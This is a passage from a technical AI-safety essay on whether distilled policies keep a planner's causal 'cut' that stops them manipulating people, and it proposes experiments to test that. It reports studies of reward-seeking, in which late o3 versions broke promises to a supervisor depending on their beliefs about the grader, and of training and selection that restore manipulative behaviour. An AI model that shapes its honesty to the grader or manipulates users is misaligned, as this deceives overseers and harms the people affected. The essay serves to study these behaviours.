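*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) tested a similar network under larger shifts. This network had the same number of weights but learned only Stockfish's preferred move in each position. Its training data excluded all positions with more pieces of one kind than a game starts with, or with two bishops of one side on the same color of square. The paper measured how often the network played a legal move and how often it chose Stockfish's move.

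| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56% |
| Too many pieces of one kind | 97% | 30% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96% | 23% |
| 2–4 rooks and 3–15 knights for White | 90% | 2% |

The fall in agreement partly reflects how many good moves a position has. In the shuffled starting positions, the network's move was among Stockfish's ten best 89 percent of the time, though these positions have at most 20 legal moves. On puzzles with one clearly best move, agreement fell only from 70.5 percent on familiar kinds of position to 67.7 percent on unfamiliar ones.

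The network's ability to follow the rules survived much better than its ability to choose good moves. A player can check whether a move is legal by looking at the board, just as a student can follow "never push people" by looking at the action. Like the rules of chess, the cut has no exceptions in the training data, but following it requires comparing what different actions would lead to, so it is more like choosing a good move. The chess results therefore give some reason to expect the substitute rule to survive a shift better than the cut.

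One test used Horde, a chess variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. The student's teacher, ordinary Stockfish, can't play Horde because it aims for checkmate, so the student had no answers to copy. The student still made legal moves about 96 percent of the time. As Black, it won 76 of 250 games against versions of Stockfish built for such variants, although it came last in the tournament. If a severing planner's model can't represent a new kind of agent, its student may similarly have no right answer to reproduce.

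### What a robust agent must have learned

A student that does well under many shifts can't rely entirely on shallow habits. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem about what such a student must have learned. The theorem applies to an agent that makes one decision to maximize a known utility. A change can alter the variables around the agent, for example by fixing one at a certain value. The agent's regret under a change is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy for the changed world.

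Suppose the agent's regret is at most $\delta$ under every such change and every random mixture of them. For almost all problems of this kind, the agent's policies then determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects the utility. If $P(v_i\mid pa_i)$ is the true probability of a variable's value given its direct causes, and $P'$ is the recovered one, then

$$|P'(v_i\mid pa_i)-P(v_i\mid pa_i)|\le\gamma(\delta),\qquad \gamma(0)=0.$$

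For small $\delta$, the error bound $\gamma(\delta)$ grows in proportion to $\delta$. An agent with no regret gives an exact model.

The proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose an agent is rewarded for correctly predicting whether a person will leave the path. An experimenter rings a bell with probability $p$ and otherwise holds the person in place. If the bell makes the person leave with probability $q$, the person leaves with probability $pq$ overall. An agent with no regret switches its prediction from "stay" to "leave" when $pq$ passes one half. If it switches at $p=0.625$, then $q$ must be 0.8.

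The theorem assumes that someone tells the agent which change has occurred. This makes the task easier, so an agent that copes without being told needs at least as much knowledge. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. A severed path violates this because it runs from the action through the person to the score. Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to such cases. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it in 2025 to sequential decisions whose effects pass through the environment.

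Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem about agents that pursue many different goals in one environment. Each goal can require up to $n$ steps in sequence, and the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. If $P$ is the probability that an action leads from one state to another, an observer can recover it from the agent's choices with an error of at most

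$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P=0.8$, $\delta=0.1$ and $n=101$, the error is at most about 0.06. The method repeatedly offers the agent two incompatible goals and infers from its choice which one is more achievable. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the recovered model became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals, even though the agent failed completely at some of them. An agent concerned only with immediate results provably need not have learned these probabilities.

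Neither theorem applies directly to a student that has kept the cut. When a bell is available, such a student takes the long way and earns 1 instead of 9, so its regret by the ordinary score is large. Its regret by the severed score is zero, but by that score its choices reveal only the cut model, in which bells don't move people. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says this kind of inference is possible when the agent's utility is known. An observer who wrongly assumed the student was maximizing the ordinary score would conclude that it didn't know bells work.

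The theorems become relevant when the same student has other tasks, such as predicting whether an alarm will clear a building or calling out to warn someone about a falling branch. To do these reliably under many changes in conditions, it needs to have learned how people respond to sounds. The policy then contains the link that the cut is supposed to leave out, so the cut has to be in how the student selects actions. Even a small controller that was protected because it initially had no representation of bells may lose that protection as developers widen its training.

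Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that a policy encodes a model, but not that the agent plans with it. Finding out whether the agent does so requires looking inside the network.

### Look-ahead inside chess and Sokoban networks

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, contains a network that learned to imitate a planner by predicting how often a search visited each possible move in each training position. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied this network without search, on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version didn't. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity, could identify the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy.

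Jenner and colleagues tested whether the network used this information by replacing the activity on that future move's destination square with activity from a slightly altered position. On average, this reduced the odds of the correct first move as much as a drop in its probability from 50 to 13 percent would. Replacing the activity on most other squares had much less effect. This is good evidence that a policy trained to match a search can learn some look-ahead of its own. But the evidence comes from hard puzzles that the network solved, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

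A network may find the right answer by looking ahead and still not act on it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, decoded the move that Leela's network favored after each layer. In 8,648 hard puzzles, an intermediate layer favored the correct move but the final output didn't. The look-ahead was still working, but later layers had shifted toward safer play, and 87 percent of the puzzles required a sacrifice. When the team adjusted the network's activity to make it less sensitive to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles.

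Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training on these puzzles, and it gave the correct move an average of 93 percent of its visits, so the training objective was not at fault. A preference suited to ordinary games probably overrode the calculation in unusual ones.

A student could lose the cut this way, by computing the severed score and then following a habit instead. It would be more worrying if a student worked out that ringing the bell is worth 9, then held back because of a reluctance it learned in training. On the training data, it would behave the same as if it had cut the path. But if an unfamiliar situation weakened the reluctance, the student would already have a plan for using the person.

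Networks can also learn to plan without a planner to copy. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned the game from rewards alone. Probes could detect where the network planned to push each box, and it abandoned a blocked route for a longer one. Editing these internal plans changed its actions. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a similar network's plan predicted its actions about 50 steps in advance.

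*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces how such a network builds its plans. The network's memory consists of channels, each a grid of values covering the board. A high value in one of the 59 "path channels" means a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels stored from earlier steps reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. The connections between path channels encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a model of the game. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and negative values at walls stop the paths. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after the researchers strengthened the connections between path channels by a factor of 1.4.

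Sokoban has no people to manipulate, and every route to a solution is allowed, so these studies don't show whether a network would learn to leave a causal path out of its planning. But the networks' treatment of walls suggests a simple way it could. In the severing planner's model with a fixed baseline, a person blocking the short way acts as a wall, because nothing the agent does will move them. A network could get the same result by putting negative values on the person's square. It would then take the long way regardless of what bells were available or how much reward the short way offered, and it would take the short way once the person had left. It would still have to recognize the person, though, and might not put negative values on the square of someone sitting down.

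## What further training and selection do to the cut

A network that treats the person on the path as a wall may stop doing so when its weights change. A severing planner deletes the causal path before every choice. Its developer can give it newer data, a better model of people or a longer search, and it will still leave the path out unless somebody edits the deletion step. A student has no such step. The weights that reproduce its effect are among those that also recognize people and find the ice cream, and later training can adjust any of them to raise the student's score.

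### Sixty steps

Suppose a student has copied the severing planner almost perfectly. When the person is on the path, the student takes the long way 99 percent of the time and pushes the person into the river the other 1 percent. Once the short way is open, the student takes it, as the planner does. A developer then trains this student on the undiscounted real return, so a run with a push earns 10 and a run without one earns 1.

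If the student pushes with probability $p$, its average return is $10p+(1-p)=1+9p$. The network gives each of the two actions a number called a logit, and the difference between the logits is the log-odds of pushing, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The gradient is $9p(1-p)$ for one logit and $-9p(1-p)$ for the other, so each training step raises the log-odds by

$$\text{step size}\times 18\,p(1-p).$$

With exact steps of size 0.1, the student reaches even odds of pushing after about 60 steps, most of them while the probability is still low. The probability takes about 29 steps to rise from 1 to 2 percent, but only about 8 to rise from 10 to 50 percent, because training seldom reinforces an action that the policy seldom takes. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* lists "rich-get-richer" dynamics like this among the ways a policy's starting point shapes its reinforcement learning.

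A more accurate copy therefore lasts longer. If the student initially pushed once in 10,000 runs, the same calculation would give about 5,600 steps. Real training also estimates the gradient from sampled runs, and at that rate only about 1% of 100-run batches would contain a push. If the student never pushed, training would have no pushes to reinforce.

Further training on the severed reward does little to reduce the student's pushing. Without a discount, pushing and taking the long way both score 1, so the gradient is zero and the student keeps pushing 1 percent of the time. With a discount of 0.9, a push scores 0.9, and the log-odds of pushing fall at a rate of only $0.2\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a push. Halving that probability from 1 percent would take about 5,000 steps.

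This imbalance matters if a developer trains on a mixture of the real and severed returns. At the same discount, a push gains 8 points of real return and loses 0.1 points of severed return. If the real return has weight $w$ in the mixture, training favors pushing whenever $8w>0.1(1-w)$, or $w$ above about 1.2 percent, so even a mixture with 98 percent of its weight on the severed return would weaken the cut.

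A real network shares its weights across many situations, so these step counts won't carry over, but the direction of the effect should, provided the student sometimes uses the severed path and doing so raises the new score.

### When the planner and the student train each other

Developers can repeat distillation over many rounds. In expert iteration, a planner searches with the student's help and finds better choices than the student would make alone. The student learns to imitate those choices, then helps with the next search. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learned in much the same way.

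The student usually suggests promising actions so that the planner needn't search them all. A second output estimates the value of a situation, which is the total reward expected from there onward, and the planner uses this estimate wherever its search stops. TD-MPC2, the robot planner, also ends its searches with such an estimate.

In expert iteration, the value function can bring the severed path back, even though the planner reapplies the cut in every round and can correct a student that has drifted. Suppose the planner looks one step ahead and can choose only between barging and taking the long way. In its cut model, barging leaves the person where they are, so the planner scores barging as 0.9 times the value of facing a blocked path.

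Now suppose the developer trains that value on what really happened in the student's runs. A student that pushes with probability $p$ and otherwise takes the long way earns an average of

$$V=(1-p)\times 1+p\times 9=1+8p$$

from the blocked path. The planner prefers barging when $0.9(1+8p)>1$, or when $p$ exceeds about 1.4 percent. Below that threshold, the planner takes the long way and the next student learns to push less. Above it, the planner itself starts to barge, the next student copies it, and the value climbs toward 9. The planner's model of the world has the correct cut throughout. The severed path has returned through one number that the model doesn't compute.

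The developer can close this leak by training the value function on severed returns. Approval based on observed outcomes caused the same problem in MONA's loan experiment.

The student's suggestions are a smaller risk, since the planner still scores them in its cut model. The suggestions matter when scores are equal, as they are here without a discount. A planner that breaks ties in favor of the student's suggestion will adopt the student's habits.

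Even if the loop has none of these leaks, later training or selection can introduce them. If the developer finishes with a stage of training on real returns, the calculation of the sixty steps applies again. The developer may instead save several versions of the student and deploy whichever does best with real users, which lets the path affect the selection even if every gradient left it out. If three versions push 0, 1 and 2 percent of the time, their real returns average 1.00, 1.09 and 1.18, so the developer will pick the one that pushes most.

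### Selection around short-sighted learners

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, were the first to demonstrate this kind of selection. They started with learners that improved only their immediate score, then added an outer loop of population-based training. At regular intervals, this loop replaced the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusted settings such as the learning rate.

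They designed two "unit tests", named after the small checks programmers run on code. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers with mean zero and is penalized for squared error. The best immediate prediction for both is zero. But if the learner's second prediction exceeds 0.5, the first number at the next step will be exactly zero. The learner can therefore accept an extra average squared error of about 0.25 now to make its next prediction easier.

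The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous choice. Its rewards are:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last round** | −½ | −1 |
| **Cooperated last round** | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by half a point and lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that counts only its current reward should defect, although steady defection earns −½ per round and steady cooperation earns 0. Cooperation counts as failure here because it benefits the learner only through its effect on its own later situation, which the training was supposed to exclude.

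Learners without the outer loop almost always passed both tests. When population-based training was added as the outer loop, they often failed, especially with a large population and short intervals. The reward was unchanged, and no learner's own updates gave any weight to the future. A large population is more likely to include an unusual learner that happens to cooperate, and the outer loop then copies it.

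Krueger and colleagues changed the outer loop to find out what caused the cooperation. When they replaced it with one that maximized total reward over each interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. A longer optimization horizon in the outer loop than in the learners could explain that result, but not why population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one step. They attribute the one-step result to cooperators tending to be in the better situation, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too.

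This correlation can mislead a learner with no outer loop. Q-learning estimates how much reward follows each action. The team's version counted only immediate rewards and usually repeated whichever action it currently favored. As a result, most of its cooperation followed cooperation, which earns 0, and most of its defection followed defection, which earns −½. In 10 of 30 runs, it learned to cooperate most of the time, and in longer runs this persisted for 50,000 steps. This required a contrived start, with an invented memory of defecting for −½ and an opening round that treated the learner as having just cooperated. Without that start, it always learned to defect.

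Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates then improves the next round for whichever learner arrives after it, and gains nothing itself. Swapping reduced failures on both tests nearly to the level seen without an outer loop, and no Q-learning run ended up mostly cooperating. But with only 10 learners and an interval of one step, the learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. In the team's recommender simulation, swapping did not significantly change the drift that population-based training caused. The team thinks swapping is unsuitable there because the users in different copies become less alike, so the best recommendations for one copy may not suit the next.

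The unit-test learners had only one or two adjustable predictions or probabilities, and none had copied a planner. But the experiment is closely relevant to the cut, because selection restored a path that the training signal left out. A company runs a similar outer loop when it tries several recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks.

### Habits that spread alongside the reward

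A developer could sever every score, including those used for selection, and still strengthen behavior that moves the delicate state. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how this happens with an equation that the geneticist George Price developed for natural selection. Let $s$ measure some trait of an output, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which a training step changes that output's probability. If the trait of a given output stays fixed, the average level $T$ of the trait changes by

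$$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s).$$

Training makes a trait more common if it tends to make outputs with that trait more likely, whatever the reason. Suppose 20 percent of a recommender's choices have sensational headlines, and a training step makes each of those choices 1.1 times as likely, raising their share to 22 percent. The severed score may have rewarded these choices only for today's clicks, but if they also shift users' tastes, the recommender will now shift tastes more often.

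To test the equation, Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt contained a suggested answer, and the team varied how often it was right. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. After 100 updates, they gave the model wrong suggestions and measured how often changing the suggestion changed its answer.

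When the training suggestions had been right at least half the time, the models ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. When the training suggestions had been right 10 or 25 percent of the time, or had been absent, the effect stayed near zero. The questions had four options, so a suggestion that is right 25 percent of the time is no better than a random guess. The equation's estimate of the final change was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

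The reward in this experiment was accurate, and a model that solved every problem would have received the maximum reward. Following the suggestion was a substitute rule that spread because it was correlated with success. A similar rule could replace a cut during later training on a task unrelated to the delicate state. The equation can't predict whether this will happen, because it only accounts for a change between two existing versions of a model.

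Behavior can also drift when the reward doesn't depend on it. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studies the strange wording that language models develop in their written reasoning when they are rewarded for answers that a program can check, regardless of how the reasoning reads. Koller proves that such training permits unlimited drift, whereas supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given text, does not. The drift appeared in experiments on reasoning tasks that were new to the model. Koller also proves that limiting the drift necessarily limits the expected reward.

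The comparison with severance is loose. Continued imitation of a severing planner penalizes the student for departing from the planner's choices in any recorded situation, while reinforcement learning on an unrelated task may not penalize such departures at all. If the cut merely drifts, the student could become either more or less willing to use people, whereas training on real returns pushes it in one direction.

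### Learning what the grader wants

A policy trained on severed scores may learn another substitute rule, which is to do whatever is rewarded by the grader, the process that scores its outputs. Such a policy will behave as if it had learned the cut as long as it believes that its grader leaves the path out of the score. If a prompt leads it to believe that a new grader counts total clicks, it will start changing users' tastes without any further training.

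Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this kind of rule in versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The versions came from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The team trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

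The documents have to mention both parties, because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too, and then adopt it to please the users. The team also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognize a test. To check the method, they applied it to three models they had trained to please a known party. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

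The honesty test put the o3 versions in a situation where they could finish a programming task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. These are the rates at which they broke it:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty thus depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The same tendency appeared in harmless choices of programming style, where the o3 versions followed the grader's preference more as training went on, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed little. Training another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests had a similar effect, raising its average shift toward the grader's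 preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a measurable effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The results could differ because of the models, how they were trained, or how well they learned the invented beliefs.

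Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to compare reward-seeking, which involves reasoning about reward, with habits that earn reward without such reasoning. In the model, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to win out, even when it starts out very rare. One plausible reason is that, for a fixed amount of training, a habit suited to one environment gets less practice as more environments are added, while a strategy that works in all of them gets practice in each.

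This complicates the case for varied training data. Adding bells, crates and gates to the barging world would help prevent a policy from learning "never push people", but it could also favor "do what the grader rewards", which gets the highest reward in every variation. "Ignore your own effect on the person" is equally general, so diversity alone doesn't determine which one a policy learns. Neither the o3 experiment nor the toy model included a severed path, so they only suggest how a policy might imitate the cut.

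### How long a trained absence lasts

The closest thing to a test of the sixty steps in a large model is to train in some good behavior and then train against it. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning, 5 percent of which rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They then fine-tuned both this model and one from before the reinforcement learning to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far each model's score fell, on scales where 1 is best.

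| Evaluation | Fall without the earlier training | Fall with it |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The earlier training protected behavior that the bad advice didn't directly concern, but gave little protection to the health advice. Jagadeesh and colleagues caution that the benefit may come from large amounts of reinforcement learning in general, because the comparison model had received none. Tuning a recommender on real clicks directly rewards it for what the cut excluded, so the cut would probably hold up more like the health advice than like the general scores.

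Training a model by imitation can leave its original capability easy to restore. Bruce Lee and colleagues showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), a study of unlearning, which means training a model to lose some knowledge or skill. They took a model with an unwanted capability and trained it to imitate one that had never learned it. The model's behavior changed as intended, but a few steps of further training brought the capability back. When they instead trained a student with random starting weights on an unlearned model's outputs, the student learned the wanted behavior and was much slower to relearn the unwanted capability.

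A version of their method that needs less computation adds noise to the weights of an unlearned model, then trains the noisy copy to imitate the original. More noise makes the skill harder to recover, but repairing the model then takes more computation. At its strongest setting, the method produced a model as robust as one trained from scratch without the unwanted data, using 60 to 80 percent of the computation.

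A pretrained student of a severing planner resembles the first imitator, because later training only has to connect what it has already learned about people to its choices. A student that started from random weights would have to learn about people first. That gives it some protection against learning elaborate manipulation, but none against reinforcement of actions it already takes by accident. For example, the barging student doesn't need a model of people to learn from the pushes it makes 1 percent of the time.

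Distillation can also pass on more than the records appear to contain. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues prompted a language model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and trained another copy of the original model on them. When they asked this student for its favorite animal, it named the owl more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent before the training. The effect did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models. The paper proves that if a student shares its teacher's starting weights, a small enough step of imitation on any data will not move it away from the teacher.

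A student can't acquire the cut from a severing planner in this way, because the planner is a program, not a network with the student's starting weights. The risk comes later, when one trained policy teaches another. A company might tune a recommender on clicks and then use it to write or label the data for its successor. Zershaaneh Qureshi notes in a summary of an interview about such research that removing a teacher's visibly bad outputs may not be enough, because a trait can survive in subtler patterns and appear in one student but not another. If both recommenders began as copies of the same model, the new one could inherit a tendency to change users' tastes, even if none of the articles in its training data change them.

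## How to test for the cut and how to preserve it

A severing planner makes the same choice no matter how strongly its actions affect the delicate state. An experimenter can test whether a student has inherited this property by putting it in two worlds that differ only in the strength of that effect, telling it which world it is in, and comparing its choices.

Kenton and colleagues give a reason for this comparison. In their account, a system tries to influence something only if it would act differently when its influence worked differently. Their example is a mouse on ice, with cheese that usually lies to its right. Three times in four, the ice carries the mouse in the direction it chose. If the mouse knew that the ice usually carried it the opposite way, it would set off to the left. A student that has kept the cut should adapt, like the mouse, to most changes in its surroundings, but not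 to changes in how its actions affect the person.

### Three teachers and a pair of worlds

The only addition the barging world needs is a notice at the start of each run that names a device, what it moves and how often it works. In training, the agent can push people and pull levers that lift crates off the short way. Bells appear only in the test.

The test uses three planners, each of which teaches a student. The first severs the path through the person's position, with a fixed baseline and a discount of 0.9. The second plans in the ordinary way. The third also uses an accurate model but subtracts 20 points whenever it moves a person. It is included because a strong penalty can look like a cut. When the short way is worth 10 points, the first and third planners make the same choices throughout training, so their students would learn from identical records. Some training runs should therefore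 offer more than about 23 points for the short way, which is enough to make the third planner push the person.

The experimenter should test the severing planner before distilling it. Kenton and colleagues show why with a recommender that maximizes the clicks predicted by a model of its user. The system's causal graph contains no path through the user's changed opinions. But if developers fitted the user model to past clicks, its predictions already reflect how recommendations change people. If people became easier to sway, the predictions would change, and so would the recommendations. The experimenter should therefore rebuild the planner from new data in each world and compare the two versions' choices. If the choices differ, the cut was missing before distillation began.

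In the test itself, the student faces many pairs of runs. A person blocks the short way and a bell is available. In one run of each pair the bell always makes the person step aside, in the other it never does, and the notice is accurate. The main measurement is

$$D = P(\text{ring}\mid\text{bell works})-P(\text{ring}\mid\text{bell never works}).$$

$D$ is 0 for the severing planner and 1 for the ordinary planner.

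The subtraction removes ringing unrelated to the person. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small grids described in text. When a grid contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, perhaps because keys usually matter in games. A student might ring a useless bell for a similar reason, but it would do so in both worlds.

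The notice's wording can also change behavior. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) describes GPT-4 translating French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refusing when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence may simply have made the danger explicit. Some pairs should therefore use sham notices that differ in wording but state the same reliability for the bell. If the model does not believe the notice, the experimenter could instill the two beliefs by fine-tuning, as Højmark and colleagues did.

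If a student never rings in 300 runs, the experimenter can be 95 percent confident only that it rings in fewer than about 1 percent of runs. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs. In the earlier calculation for pushing, the cut lasted 60 steps of further training at the first rate and 5,600 at the second. Reading the probability straight from the network would take less computation, but this doesn't work well for models that reason in writing before they act. Arghal and colleagues found that the probability of the chosen action approaches 1 once the reasoning is complete, so they counted actions over repeated runs.

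### Students that pass for the wrong reason

A student can have a $D$ of zero for reasons other than having kept the cut, and three more tests detect most of them. The first raises the reward for the short way to 1,000 while the bell works. The second replaces the person with a crate and varies the reliability of the lever that lifts the crate. The third puts the person beside the short way without blocking it.

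| What the student learned | Bell works, short way worth 10 | Bell works, short way worth 1,000 | Lever becomes reliable | Person beside the open path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cut | Long way | Long way | Starts pulling it | Short way |
| Ordinary planning | Rings | Rings | Starts pulling it | Short way |
| Never push people | Rings | Rings | Starts pulling it | Short way |
| Moving a person costs 20 points | Long way | Rings | Starts pulling it | Short way |
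| Ignore all notices | Long way | Long way | No change | Short way |
| Keep away from people | Long way | Long way | Starts pulling it | Long way |
| The cut is absent, but the student doesn't know what bells do | Long way | Long way | Starts pulling it | Short way |

The experimenter should deliberately train controls that follow the last three rules, to confirm that the tests detect them. The lever also controls for effort. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) found that most models could estimate a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but did much worse when it was one step in building a tower. A student might neglect the bell only because using it takes an extra step. If the student also pulls a lever that needs just as much planning, that explanation becomes unlikely.

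No test with a finite reward can rule out every penalty. A student that subtracts $c$ points for moving a person will leave a perfectly reliable bell alone until the short way is worth more than $(1+c)/0.9$ points. If the student leaves the bell alone when the short way is worth 1,000 points, that rules out only penalties below 899 points.

Ignorance of bells produces the same row as the cut, so the experimenter has to measure the student's skill separately. Everitt and colleagues do this by testing each skill in its own subtask, then working out what return the model could achieve if it used those skills fully. Their measure is the model's gain over random play, as a fraction of the gain it could have made. For the present purpose, the best return without the path can replace random play:

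$$\frac{R_{\text{student}}-R_{\text{no path}}}{R_{\text{skill}}-R_{\text{no path}}}.$$

Suppose a student gets the person to move 90 percent of the time when told to ring the bell. It could then average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 without discounting. If it actually averages 1, the ratio is 0, so it has the skill and doesn't use it. For a student that can't work the bell at all, the ratio is undefined (0/0), and its failure to move the person is not evidence of a cut.

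Testing whether the policy agrees with the planner on familiar cases would miss most of these distinctions, because several of the rules give identical choices there. For a recommender, a small drift in users' tastes is also poor evidence of the cut, because drift depends partly on how accurate the recommendations are, as in the simulation by Farquhar and colleagues. A recommender that steers people clumsily could cause less drift than one that serves them well. Drift will also differ between the paired worlds even when the recommendations are identical, because users in one world are more impressionable. The experimenter should therefore compare the recommendations themselves.

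### Finding out why a student reacts

If $D$ is well above zero, the student has failed the invariance test, but it may not be using the person as a means. The experimenter can check this with a follow-up based on Kenton and colleagues' mouse, which would stop adapting to the ice if the cheese no longer depended on where the mouse ended up. In the barging world, the equivalent change is to take the ice cream off the short way. A student that rang to clear the path should then stop ringing. If it still reacts to the bell's reliability, it has probably learned some unrelated association with the notice.

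Another check, from Ward and colleagues, is to guarantee the outcome and see whether the behavior changes. In the earlier example, an ordinary recommender chooses article B over article A, by 18 clicks to 16, because B shifts the user's tastes. If it learns that the tastes will shift the same way whichever article it shows, A gains the same 5 later clicks and leads 21 to 18, so the recommender switches to A. A recommender that showed B only because it favors short articles would keep showing B.

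Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioral test agrees with a definition based on the agent's own beliefs if the agent acts optimally under every change and switches only for a strict gain. Trained networks don't meet those conditions, so the test's result is evidence about a student's reasons but not proof.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticizes the method in *Discovering Agents* because its result can depend on which variables the modeler labels as mechanisms, and because it classifies systems only as agents or non-agents. The paper proposes a continuous measure instead. The bell experiment doesn't require deciding whether the student is an agent, and the size of $D$ is more useful than a pass or fail. A student with $D=0.02$ is much closer to the planner than one with $D=0.8$, although further training could close the gap.

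### A second stage of training

The second stage measures how quickly each student starts using the path once training rewards it. The unlearning experiments by Lee and colleagues, in which some imitators quickly relearned a removed skill, are a good template. In one test, where the skill was Korean, they trained each network on Korean text for 500 steps at several learning rates, then compared its fastest progress with that of a network that had never learned Korean.

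The experimenter could train the barging students on a fixed set of runs in which an agent rings the bell and takes the short way, and count how many training steps each student needs before it rings the bell half the time. If the students instead had to discover the bell through their own actions, the result would depend heavily on how often each one happened to ring it at the start.

Two reference networks help interpret the students' learning speeds. The first has never learned how people respond to sounds. The second has the same pretraining as the students but was not distilled from any planner. If the severing planner's student learns as slowly as the first network, it probably lacks the knowledge. If it learns as fast as the second, distillation has added no lasting resistance.

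A student that learns quickly may still have had a real cut, because it could leave its effect on people out of every choice and yet need only a small change to start including it. Comparing it with the penalizing planner's student is more informative. If both learn to use the bell at the same speed, the cut is no harder to train away than a penalty, though it may still generalize better to new situations.

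### Looking inside the network

Behavioral tests cover only the devices and rewards that someone thought to try. A student could compute that ringing is worth 9 and then not ring, which could look identical to the cut in every test. Internal checks might reveal this, and they might also show that a student treats the person as a wall.

Arghal and colleagues used probes on GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity to identify the contents of roughly 70 percent of grid cells. After the model had reasoned, the probes could predict its next move 66 percent of the time. The team also replaced internal activity to make the model act as if the goal or the agent were elsewhere, but its choices changed only when they replaced activity in all layers at once. Replacing it in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had worked, had no effect.

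Decoding the bell's reliability from a student's internal activity is weak evidence against the cut, because a faithful student may still represent the fact that bells move people. Intervening on that activity is more informative. The experimenter can take the student's activity from a run where the bell works and insert it into a run where the bell doesn't, then do the same for the lever. If the swap changes the student's use of the lever but not of the bell, that supports the cut. If neither changes, the swap may have missed the relevant activity.

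*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* suggests a more ambitious test. If a version of LCDT tagged agents cleanly, an overseer might be able to check both that a model decides by something like LCDT and that its tagged causal model is acceptable. The post acknowledges that a model could be myopic in some other way and fail this check. The student that treats people as walls could plausibly fail this way, since it may have no tagged model of agents to inspect. Current methods recover parts of a network's map or plan, but they are far from recovering its whole decision procedure.

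### Keeping the cut

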